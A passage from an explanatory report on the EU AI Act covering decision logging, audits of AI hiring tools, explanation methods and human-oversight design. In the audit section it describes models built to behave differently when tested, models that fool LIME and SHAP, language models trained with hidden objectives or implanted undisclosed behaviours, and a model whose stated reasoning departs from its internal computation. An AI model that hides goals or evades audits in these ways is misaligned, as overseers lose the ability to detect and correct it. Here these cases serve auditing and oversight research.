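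A company that rents such a model over the internet usually can't save a copy of it. Once the model's maker withdraws or changes the version the company used, nobody outside the maker can replay the decision. To avoid this, the company can negotiate for access to a fixed version or use a model it can download. It may also not know how the maker trained the model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) discusses Article 12 together with recital 71, which lists the data and the training process among the information needed for traceability.

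Agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out a series of steps, can spread one decision over several logs. One agent might read the CVs, a second check degrees on university websites and a third write the ranking. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) specifies six properties that a record needs so that the decision can be reconstructed, but finds that in such systems no single log contains the complete decision. The paper proposes a protocol for tracing decisions between agents but does not yet specify it formally. Meanwhile, the company could give each recruitment task a number that every agent must attach to its log entries. The agents should also save the web pages they read, because a university may later change its site.

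### Making tampering visible

A company may have a motive to alter its own logs if they could embarrass it. Article 12 does not mention tampering, but a hash chain makes it much easier to detect. The software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash: hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ), where eₙ is the new entry and H is the hash function. If someone alters entry 500, its stored hash no longer matches, and if they correct that hash, the one stored for entry 501 no longer matches.

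A dishonest company could still recalculate every hash from entry 500 onwards. But if it has to send the latest hash to an outside timestamping service every hour, the service's dated copy will not match a chain rewritten later. The service learns nothing about the applicants from the hash. The eIDAS Regulation, the EU's law on electronic trust services, gives "qualified" timestamps a legal presumption that the time is accurate and the data are intact.

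This method does not show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, and it does little to protect entries made since the last timestamp. It also does not reveal events that the system never logged. An employer can check for missing applications by comparing the number it received with the number in the log.

*Right to History* (2026) proposes software called PunkGo that keeps a tamper-evident record of what AI agents do on a person's own computer. It argues that Article 12 assumes a central provider who controls the log, whereas someone running an agent at home is provider, deployer and overseer at once. The technical problem is real, because a provider cannot keep logs it never receives. But the legal argument is doubtful, because the Act does not count private users as deployers, and running a program that someone else supplies does not make a person its provider.

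### Keeping logs and deleting personal data

The GDPR requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. It also gives people a right to erasure. A log detailed enough to reconstruct a recruitment decision contains most of an applicant's work history, so the AI Act's record-keeping requirements are in tension with the GDPR.

During the first six months, the employer can refuse to erase the required logs because the GDPR's right to erasure doesn't apply to data that the employer is legally required to process. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* calls the six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. But the exception covers only what the law requires. Article 12 doesn't specify which fields to log for recruitment, so the employer needs a reason for each one it keeps, and a photograph that the model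 doesn't receive as input would be hard to justify.

After six months, the employer needs another reason to keep the data, such as the defence of legal claims. In France, a person has five years from discovering discrimination to sue for damages. Six months is also short for detecting discrimination that is visible only across thousands of decisions. A reasonable compromise would be to keep full records for disputed decisions and a small random sample of the others, and to remove names, contact details and CV files from the rest. The employer should set a final deletion date for all the records.

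Erasing an applicant's entry would also break the hash chain. The company can avoid this by storing the personal data elsewhere and putting into the chain only a hash computed from the data and a long random number. When it deletes the data and the random number, the chain still works, and the remaining hash is practically useless for identifying the applicant. The company must also delete any backup copies.

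The water controller raises fewer of these problems because pressures and flows in large mains are rarely personal data. But the record of which operator took over the pumps is personal data, and the utility should limit who can see it so that managers do not use it for general surveillance of staff.

### The logging standards

Standards bodies are preparing two documents on logging. The international one is ISO/IEC 24970, which CEN circulated in draft to European standards bodies as *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The draft lists events that can trigger logging, including software errors, unusual inputs, drift and human intervention, and says that logs may include snapshots of a model's state. The provider must explain how it chose the events to log and what happens when the log's memory is full. The choice of events depends on risk, and the draft's introduction says that developers cannot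 fully know what is important to log until a system is running.

The European document, prEN 18229-1, applies these techniques to the Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes the division of labour as deliberate, with the international standard supplying the technical foundation and the European one connecting it to the law. As CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows, the draft treats the absence of an expected change as an event, so the utility would consider logging a pump's failure to start. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs long enough for someone to identify and attribute the harm, which for a CV ranker could take much longer than six months.

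For traceability, the European draft requires only that the logs contain enough information for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A provider could meet that test without being able to replay a decision. Authorities would then know that the right version of the CV ranker was running, but not whether an applicant missed out on an interview because of a career gap.

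Voting on the international draft ended in February 2026, and the standard had reached the final draft stage by June. CEN plans to publish prEN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027 and the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 on 14 June 2027. If the European Commission then reviewed and cited them as quickly as it did the quality management standard, the company would have about three months before the rules for CV rankers apply in December. It should start working from the drafts now, because it can change the format of its logs later but cannot recover information it never recorded.

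## Auditing a learned system

Good records let an engineer replay a single decision. An auditor uses these records and other evidence to judge a whole system or the organisation behind it. The AI Act does not require an independent audit of the CV ranker, since the company assesses its own system. But an employer may commission one before buying, and an authority may investigate after a complaint.

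### What an auditor can examine

| Subject | What the auditor receives | What the auditor does | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation | Procedures, minutes, training records and interviews with staff | Follows a sample of releases through the company's approval process | Whether the company does what its procedures prescribe |
| The documentation | The technical file, test reports and descriptions of the data | Looks for gaps and contradictions, and traces figures back to the original results | Whether the evidence supports the company's claims, provided the evidence is genuine |
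| The system's behaviour | The system or its logs, with applicants' characteristics and, if possible, outcomes | Runs test cases or analyses past decisions | How the tested version treated the tested cases |

A system can pass one of these audits and fail another. Suppose the CV-ranking company follows its release procedure exactly but measures only accuracy. It would pass an audit of the organisation, but a reader of the technical file would notice that nobody had measured how many suitable older applicants the system missed. A behavioural audit could measure that directly for the April version, but it would give no assurance that anyone will test the July version.

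### How much access an audit needs

An auditor with access only to outputs, often called query or black-box access, can send applications to the CV ranker and read the scores. An auditor with access to internals can inspect the model's parameters and intermediate calculations too. Some auditors can also examine the training data and question the staff who built the system.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that queries alone cannot support a rigorous audit. One reason is that they can easily miss a rare failure. If the ranker read just 30 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there would be about 1.07 billion (2³⁰) possible applicants, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take twelve days. Real CVs vary in far more ways. An auditor with the parameters can find, in a single calculation, how the score responds to a small change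 in each input, and can search directly for applications that cause failures. Queries also reveal little about why a failure occurs, which makes it hard to tell whether a repair has worked.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see material from outside the model, such as training data and the developer's own test results. In the utility's case, an auditor might find within minutes of reading the training records that they include no drought, but could miss this after weeks of testing the controller on ordinary days. Deeper access makes it easier to steal a model or leak personal data. To limit these risks, an auditor can run the analyses on the developer's machines without taking a copy of the parameters.

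*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access gives concrete evidence about the specific system, works for any type of model and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs more access, so the two positions are compatible. But its claim that query results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice is too strong. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, recognised emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. An auditor of the CV ranker should therefore check that the model under test has the same hash as the one in use, and mix test applications with ordinary ones.

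One experiment supports giving auditors deeper access to a model. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the parameters and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model did not. The sample was small, with four teams and one model, and the result doesn't show how much the parameters and the data each helped.

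### What regulators can demand

Market surveillance authorities have more access than most private auditors. *Article 74* of the EU AI Act requires providers to give them full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, as far as their tasks require it. Authorities can obtain source code only on a reasoned request, and only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements and if tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

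The article does not mention a model's parameters, although a learned system's behaviour depends more on them than on its code. A provider might argue that parameters deserve the same protection as source code. An authority could reply that they are technical information it may demand under the EU's general market surveillance regulation of 2019, whose powers Article 74 preserves. The 2019 regulation also lets authorities acquire products under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, and Article 74(5) allows them to do both remotely. An inspector could therefore subscribe to the CV ranker while posing as an ordinary employer and send it invented applications.

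If one company provides both the ranker and the general-purpose model it runs on, the AI Office supervises that company. In July 2026 the European Union gave the Office power to order access to such systems and explanations of them, and to appoint outside auditors. The Office can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover on a provider that refuses to submit to an investigation.

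Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request evidence about AI systems. Under the old wording, still shown on the European Commission's *Article 77* page, they could request documentation on systems listed in Annex III and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Under the amended wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* page, they send the request to that authority, which must obtain the material from the provider or deployer where necessary. The new right covers "any information or documentation" and is no longer limited to Annex III, but these bodies now depend on the market surveillance authority, which must act "without undue delay" but has no fixed deadline. They keep any power they have under other laws to ask a company directly. If the documents are not enough to show whether an infringement occurred, they can ask the market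 surveillance authority to organise technical tests of a high-risk system.

The maximum fines, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, depend on the infringement:

| Infringement | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaches of most duties of providers and deployers | €15 million or 3 per cent |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million or 1 per cent |

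The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized firms. For breaching a provider's duties, a group with €2 billion in turnover could be fined up to €60 million, and a small firm with €20 million in turnover up to €600,000. The July amendments extended the lower figure to companies that have just outgrown the small-firm category, except for prohibited practices.

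The lower maximum fine for misleading answers may tempt a provider to hide damaging test results. However, an authority that discovers them can also fine the provider for the underlying breach, and must take the provider's cooperation into account. The rule on misleading answers does not cover lies told to a private auditor, so an employer who commissions an audit should require accurate disclosure in the contract.

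### A behavioural audit with numbers

Suppose an auditor finds that an employer using the CV ranker shortlisted 50 of 200 men and 18 of 120 women. The selection rates are 25 and 15 per cent, so the impact ratio, the women's rate divided by the men's, is 0.60. American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. EU equality law has no fixed threshold.

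With so few applicants, chance could have a large effect on the ratio. A standard method calculates the confidence interval on the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of √(1/18 − 1/120 + 1/50 − 1/200), or about 0.249. Since ln 0.60 is −0.511, the 95 per cent interval runs from e^(−0.511 − 0.489) to e^(−0.511 + 0.489), or from 0.37 to 0.98. The interval excludes 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the gap. But it includes 0.80, so the auditor cannot be confident that the underlying ratio breaks the four-fifths rule. With five times as many applicants and the same rates, the auditor could be confident of this, because the whole interval, 0.48 to 0.75, would be below 0.80.

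The ratio doesn't show what caused the difference. Suppose the employer was filling two kinds of job:

| Job | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Rate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 45 of 150 | 9 of 30 | 30 per cent |
| Administration | 5 of 50 | 9 of 90 | 10 per cent |

The totals are the same as before, but the ratio within each job is 1.00. The overall gap arises because most women applied for the job with the lower selection rate. The auditor should still ask why that rate is lower, since the employer may have set a stricter cut-off for administrative posts without a good reason.

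A bad system can also have a ratio near 1. With enough applicants, a program that ranked them at random would score close to 1 while rejecting suitable people of both sexes. The auditor therefore also needs evidence of which applicants were suitable.

### What New York's audit law produced

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to have certain automated hiring tools independently audited every year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit with impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and notify applicants that they use such a tool. The law sets no minimum ratio. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, so an employer who gives the score no more weight than other criteria may conclude that the law does not apply.

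*Null Compliance* (2024) tested the law from an applicant's point of view. In late 2023, 155 trained students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

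These low numbers do not prove that employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might have hidden an unfavourable result. The paper calls this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell compliance from non-compliance. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

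The published results looked favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But employers choose whether to publish, and one with a bad result may prefer a city fine of up to $1,500 a day to publishing evidence that could be used in a discrimination lawsuit. Auditors interviewed for a companion study described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 audits published by November 2024 and found less favourable results than the earlier study. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Part of the difference comes from the method of counting, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53 per cent.

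The quality of the data was a bigger problem. Audits could pool data from several employers, so a company's published audit might contain little or no data about its own applicants. Some audits used invented test data, including randomly generated scores, which provide no information about the tool. And 83 per cent of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. To calculate how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assigned all the unknown applicants to one group. If 40 more people in the example had not stated their sex, and all were women, the women's selection rate could be from 18/160 to 58/160, depending on how many of the 40 were selected, and the ratio from 0.45 to 1.45. Under this assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme, 70 per cent of the ratios they could check might have been below 0.8. The figure was 28 per cent when they assumed that the unknown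 applicants resembled the known ones.

For tools that score applicants, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median, although employers often interview far fewer than half of applicants. Suppose 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women score above the median. The audit reports a ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 40 applicants and 30 of them are men, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 0.33.

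The State Comptroller later examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The agency agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

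The AI Act avoids part of New York's problem because its duties depend on the system's intended purpose, not on how much weight an employer gives the score. But it does not require the CV-ranking company to publish impact ratios.

### Audits of large online platforms

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already imposes a broader audit duty. Under Article 37, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gets access to data and premises, and checks compliance with a long list of duties, including the duty to assess risks from recommendation algorithms. The opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". After either of the last two, the company has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't.

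The first audit reports came out in November 2024. They are hard to compare because one negative conclusion on any duty makes the whole opinion negative. A faulty complaint form can therefore have the same effect as a failure to assess serious risks. Auditors also use benchmarks supplied by the platforms, which matters most for vague duties such as reducing systemic risk. In some of these reports, auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. That is understandable, but it left gaps where outside evidence would have been most useful.

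These weaknesses now affect the AI Act too. When an AI system is built into a very large platform, recital 32 of the European Union's amending regulation makes the platform's risk assessments and audits the "first point of entry" for assessing the system. An example would be a CV ranker built into LinkedIn, which the Commission has designated as a very large platform. The AI Office can still investigate such a system itself.

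### Explanations as audit evidence

An auditor who finds a low ratio will want to know which inputs caused it. Feature attribution methods calculate how much each input contributed to a score. The best known, SHAP, uses Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a joint result among the players.

Suppose the average applicant scores 70, and an applicant with a career gap and a history of part-time work scores 40. If the method includes only the gap and averages over everything else, the score is 60. With only the part-time work, it is 66. Adding the gap first lowers the score by 10, and adding the part-time work then lowers it by another 20. In the opposite order, the part-time work lowers the score by 4 and the gap by another 26. The Shapley value averages each feature's effect over the two orders, giving −18 for the gap and −12 for the part-time work, which add up to the total difference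 of −30.

Another reasonable method measures how much the final score would rise without each input. Here, that is 26 points for the gap and 20 for the part-time work, which add up to more than the actual difference. Both calculations are valid, because they measure different things. Two versions of SHAP can also give different results, depending on how they fill in a missing input. If women have more career gaps, one version can attribute part of the score to sex even though the model ignores it, while another gives sex a value of zero. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues (2022) found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that popular methods often disagreed on which features mattered most, and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. A company can therefore report whichever method makes its system look best.

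A dishonest provider can design a model to mislead explanation methods. SHAP and a similar method, LIME, test a model on artificially altered inputs, which often look unlike real ones. Dylan Slack and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that discriminated on real cases but switched to a harmless rule when they detected altered ones, so the explanations pointed to harmless features. An auditor can defend against this by comparing decisions on real applicants who differ in few respects. The auditor can also treat an attribution as a hypothesis and test it by replaying decisions without the suspect input.

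Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a model's internal steps from prompt to answer, but got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In one case, the model's written explanation described adding two numbers by carrying the one, but its internal steps followed a different method. When a language model ranks applicants, its written reasons for rejecting someone are therefore weak evidence of what led to the rejection.

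*AuditBench* (2026) tested whether such methods help in practice. An AI agent used different tools to investigate 56 language models with implanted behaviours that the models did not disclose when asked. Tools that read the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only queried the models. This weakens the argument that the main thing auditors lack is access to internals, at least until the tools for using that access improve.

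### Using a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models people can read directly, rather than explain opaque ones afterwards. A separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. Rudin also disputes that readable models are generally less accurate when the data consist of meaningful, structured facts. One of her examples is a short list of rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts.

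The usual reply is that this works for tables of facts but not for images or free text, where single pixels or words mean little. Even a simple points table is unreadable if it has 5,000 entries. The CV ranker falls between tables of facts and free text. The company could use a language model to extract facts from each CV and a short points table to score them. An auditor could then see at once whether a career gap lowers the score, but extraction errors would still be hard to find.

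The company can measure how much accuracy it would lose by using the points table. If the table identified 78 per cent of suitable applicants and the existing system 80, the table would miss 40 more of the 2,000 suitable people in the test set. That may be acceptable for a system whose bias is easier to find and correct, but missing 400 more would be much harder to justify. The Act doesn't oblige the company to make this comparison, so an employer choosing between vendors should ask for it.

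## Designing a human override that can work

An audit may reveal that the CV ranker treats older applicants unfairly, but by then employers may have rejected hundreds of them. Article 14 of the AI Act aims to let people intervene earlier by overseeing a high-risk system while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording, which the July 2026 amendments left unchanged when they postponed the article's application.

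### What the provider must build

Under Article 14(1), the provider must design the system, including its user interface, so that people can oversee it effectively. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This applies particularly to risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements, so oversight adds to good design and cannot replace it.

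Paragraph 3 requires measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of hiring software can make it hold rejection emails for 24 hours, but only the employer using it can give recruiters time to reread the applications.

Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do:

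| Ability | CV ranker | Water controller |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | The recruiter knows that nobody tested the ranker on management posts | The screen shows predicted and measured pressure side by side |
| Stay aware of automation bias | The recruiter rates some applicants before seeing their rank | Simulator training includes plausible but wrong commands |
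| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows that a score of 80 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of success | The operator can see which readings led to a command |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter interviews the applicant ranked 90th | The operator sets a pump speed by hand |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The software lists applicants in order of arrival | A fixed backup controller takes over |

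The words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify the whole list. The second ability only requires overseers to stay aware of automation bias, not to be free of it. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, suggests a "forced error" mode that produces deliberate mistakes to test whether users notice them. It restricts this mode to test environments because deliberate mistakes could cause real errors in live use.

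Airport security software inserts fictional threats into live X-ray images and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). An employer could similarly place an invented, clearly unsuitable applicant near the top of a real list, provided the software removed the entry before anyone sent invitations. The utility should run such exercises only in a simulator.

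Reversing a decision takes more preparation than disregarding one. A recruiter can disregard a ranking by reading further down the list, but can reverse a rejection only while the job is open, so it is useful to build in a delay before rejection emails go out. An operator cannot reverse a burst water main, so they must be able to act before it bursts.

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* page adds two features that Article 14 does not spell out. Where appropriate, the system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override, and it should help overseers decide whether, when and how to intervene. A system that has a stop button but gives overseers no indication of when to press it would fall short of the recital.

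### Giving the overseer authority

Article 26(2), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the deployer, here the employer or utility that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own staff, so an employer can choose who oversees the ranker. But a manager who expects a recruiter to check 100 applications an hour allows 36 seconds for each, which is hard to reconcile with the "necessary support" that Article 26(2) requires.

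A Polish case shows why the formal power to override a system is not enough. Between 2014 and 2019, job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that received different levels of help. Client advisers could override the result, but the EDPS report describes excessive workloads, too little training and a lack of clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

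The same report adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sarah Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the power to act, and intentions that fit the role. The AI Act covers the first three but not the fourth. A recruiter whose bonus depends on filling posts quickly may be competent and authorised but have little reason to question a ranking that speeds up the work. The software company can't change this incentive because the employer sets the bonus.

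Because the water utility is both provider and deployer, it must design the controls and staff them. If its plan needs two operators at night but the rota has only one, it has not met its duty as a deployer, however good the interface is.

### Two people for remote biometric identification

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it.

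Suppose a stadium operator may lawfully use such a system to look for banned fans, and each guard wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false matches. If the guards' errors are independent, both confirm only 1 per cent. If the second guard sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the figure stays at 10 per cent. The rule also means that the guards miss more banned fans. If each guard independently recognises 95 per cent of correct matches, both will confirm only about 90 per cent.

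The benefit therefore depends on what "separately" means. The EDPS distinguishes sequential checks, in which the second person reviews the first person's decision, from parallel checks, in which neither knows the other's answer. Parallel checks fit the word "separately" better and give more protection, but the article does not expressly require them. According to recital 73, the two people may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and automatic log entries can be enough to prove that both checks took place.

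The two-person rule applies to law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum unless EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This exception could remove much of the rule's effect, since police and border authorities are among the most likely users of these systems. When police search recorded footage, Article 26(10) separately prohibits decisions with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output. For such a decision, an exempt police force therefore needs something more than the match, but not necessarily a second verifier.

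### How often, how fast and how well

Article 14 requires "effective" oversight without saying how often overseers must check the system, how fast they must react, what share of errors they must catch or how often anyone should test the overseers. The Commission must issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and, under the amended text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, on the deployer's duties in Article 26. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leaves these subjects to later guidance, and there was no sign of a draft on oversight in early December.

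CEN's draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, came out in Germany in August 2026 and was open for comment there until 7 October. It has clauses on the reaction timeframe, overload, testing for automation bias and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. It has separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for moving to a safe state. For biometric identification, it covers the independence of reviewers and technical barriers against using unreviewed matches. An international draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment until February 2026. Neither draft gives a provider a presumption of conformity yet.

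Providers must therefore choose their own tests for now. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that the control room has a stop button, but measuring how long operators take to press it requires a trial with simulated faults.

Such trials need to be fairly large. If operators succeed in all of 20 drills, the utility can be 95 per cent confident only that their success rate is above about 86 per cent, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. To show a rate above 95 per cent with the same confidence, it needs 59 drills without a failure.

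### Approving, supervising or reviewing afterwards

People can approve each decision before it takes effect, supervise a running system and intervene when necessary, or review decisions afterwards. Article 14 does not prescribe any of these.

| Mode | When it is feasible | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each decision | Decisions are few and can wait, and the person has enough information to judge them | Under time pressure, approval becomes a formality |
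| Supervision with power to intervene | Trouble becomes visible early enough for the person to prevent harm | Attention declines when little goes wrong |
| Review afterwards | The organisation can still correct a wrong decision, and its records are good enough to find one | Some people suffer harm before the review, and others never get one |

A recruiter who spends three minutes on each of a job's 200 applicants can approve every decision in ten hours. The water controller makes 1,440 decisions a day. Approving them at 30 seconds each would take twelve hours of work a day and delay every command to the pumps by half a minute.

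AESIA usually recommends approval before each action for high-risk systems, and its example is a doctor who validates every dose that a smart insulin pump proposes. That could work for a few doses a day, but a pump that adjusts itself every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and no doctor could approve them all for each patient. Oversight terms are also worth defining in contracts, because AESIA's guide uses "human-on-the-loop" for review after an action, while engineers often use it for live supervision.

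Operators need timely warnings to supervise the system. The EDPS cautions against assuming that a system will hand over control in unusual situations, because it may not detect that it has reached its limits. The utility should therefore trigger its alarms from measured pressure, regardless of the confidence the controller outputs for its predictions.

Reviewing a sample of decisions afterwards saves time but easily misses rare errors. If the ranker badly misreads one CV in 1,000 and the employer reviews 200 of 10,000 decisions, the chance of finding at least one of these errors is about 18 per cent. The employer can improve on this by sampling more unusual CVs and more applicants near the cut-off. It can also review the sample during the 24 hours before rejections go out, so that applicants whose CVs it finds were misread still benefit.

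### A time budget for the water controller

Whether an operator can prevent a burst depends on how fast the pressure rises and how long the operator takes to stop it. Suppose a fault makes the pressure in a main rise by 0.05 bar a second, and the pipe can safely take 1.0 bar more than its current pressure. The operator has 1.0 ÷ 0.05 = 20 seconds to stop the rise.

Suppose also that, in drills, operators take 5 seconds to notice the alarm, 15 to find the cause and 5 to enter a command, and that the valve takes another 5 to respond. In those 30 seconds the pressure rises by 1.5 bar, which takes it half a bar over the limit. The overshoot would be larger in practice, because the alarm has to ignore small fluctuations to be useful. If it sounds at 0.2 bar above normal, 4 of the 20 seconds have already passed.

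An operator who needs 30 seconds to respond cannot be the safeguard against this fault. More training might save a few seconds, but the utility would still be relying on perfect attention at three in the morning. The learned controller can't be the safeguard either, since it acts only once a minute and may have caused the fault.

The utility therefore needs an automatic trip, a simple device that opens a relief valve when the pressure crosses a fixed level. If the trip needs 2 seconds to confirm the reading and the valve needs another 6 to take effect, the pressure rises by a further 0.4 bar during those 8 seconds. With the trip level set at 0.4 bar above normal, the pressure reaches that level after 8 seconds and the valve takes effect after 16. The pressure is then 0.8 bar above normal, which leaves 0.2 bar in reserve. The trip should have its own sensor and power supply, and the controller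 must have no means of switching it off. A run-time monitor, which checks each command before it reaches the pumps, is a more elaborate device of the same kind.

The operator is still useful against slower faults. If the pressure rises by only 0.005 bar a second, the alarm sounds after 40 seconds and the trip would react after 80. That leaves the operator 40 seconds, enough to correct the fault before the trip interrupts normal service. With these settings, an operator can act first whenever the pressure rises more slowly than about 0.0067 bar a second (0.2 ÷ 30).

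Article 14 allows this division of labour, because oversight measures may be built into the system and recital 73 mentions constraints that the system cannot override. But the trip does not replace the human powers in paragraph 4. The operator must still be able to take over the pumps, and someone has to find out why the trip activated and decide when to reconnect the controller. The risk file should state which faults the operator can handle and which only the trip can.

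### Why stopping is not always safe

Article 14(4)(e) requires a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". When an employer stops the CV ranker, recruiters go back to reading applications in order of arrival, which is slow but puts nobody in danger. If the utility stops its pumps, hydrants may run dry during a fire. An insulin pump that stops can endanger its user within hours, so a better fallback is a preset dose rate that a doctor has approved.

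Machine-safety engineers distinguish several ways of stopping. The international standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

| Category | What the machine does | Effect on the pumps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors immediately | The pumps run down without control and the flow drops sharply |
| 1 | Brings the motors to a controlled stop, then cuts power | The pumps slow down gradually before the power goes off |
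| 2 | Brings the motors to a controlled stop and leaves the power on | The pumps stand still but can restart quickly |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on the risk assessment. Category 0 suits a saw, which is dangerous while it moves. In a long water main, an abrupt stop is itself dangerous, because a sudden change in flow sends a pressure wave through the pipe. The pressure changes by roughly Δp = ρ × c × Δv, where ρ is the density of water, c the speed of the wave and Δv the change in the water's speed. If a valve shuts instantly against water moving at 1 metre a second, and the wave travels at 1,000 metres a second, the pressure jumps by 1,000 × 1,000 × 1 = 1,000,000 pascals, or 10 bar, which is ten times the margin in the example. Cutting the power to a pump lowers the pressure downstream at first, but the returning wave can then raise it dangerously.

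The utility's stop button should therefore disconnect the learned controller and leave the pumps running under simpler control. One option is to run them at a fixed, moderate speed, with the relief valve and a reserve pump ready to correct extremes of pressure.

Even that state is safe only for a limited time. If the fixed speed delivers 100 cubic metres an hour more than the city uses at night, and the tank has room for 500, it will overflow after five hours. The operating instructions should state this time limit, because an operator who has pressed the stop button might otherwise assume the danger is over.

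### Handing over control

Switching controllers can change the output abruptly. Suppose the learned controller is running the pumps at 80 per cent of full speed when the operator disconnects it. The backup calculates the pump speed as k × e + I, where e is the shortfall in pressure, k is a fixed factor and I is a correction built up from past errors. If the backup has been idle, the correction may be out of date and the formula may give 55 per cent. The pump speed would then drop by 25 percentage points at once and send a pressure wave down the main.

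Engineers avoid this with a method called bumpless transfer. At the switch, the software sets I so that the backup's first output equals the current speed. If the pressure is 0.2 bar too low and k is 10 points per bar, k × e is 2, so I becomes 78 and the pumps stay at 80 per cent. The backup then adjusts the speed gradually. But if a broken sensor has just led the learned controller to order full speed, copying its last command would keep the pumps at full speed. The software should start from the last speed within safe limits and restrict how fast the speed can change.

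Handing over to a person takes longer. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs automated lane keeping, in which a car steers and controls its own speed on suitable roads. When the system needs the driver, it issues a "transition demand", and the handover follows these steps:

1. The car keeps driving itself while it asks the driver to take over. Under the UNECE rules, screens that the driver was using for other activities switch off at once.
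2. The warning becomes more insistent after four seconds at the latest.
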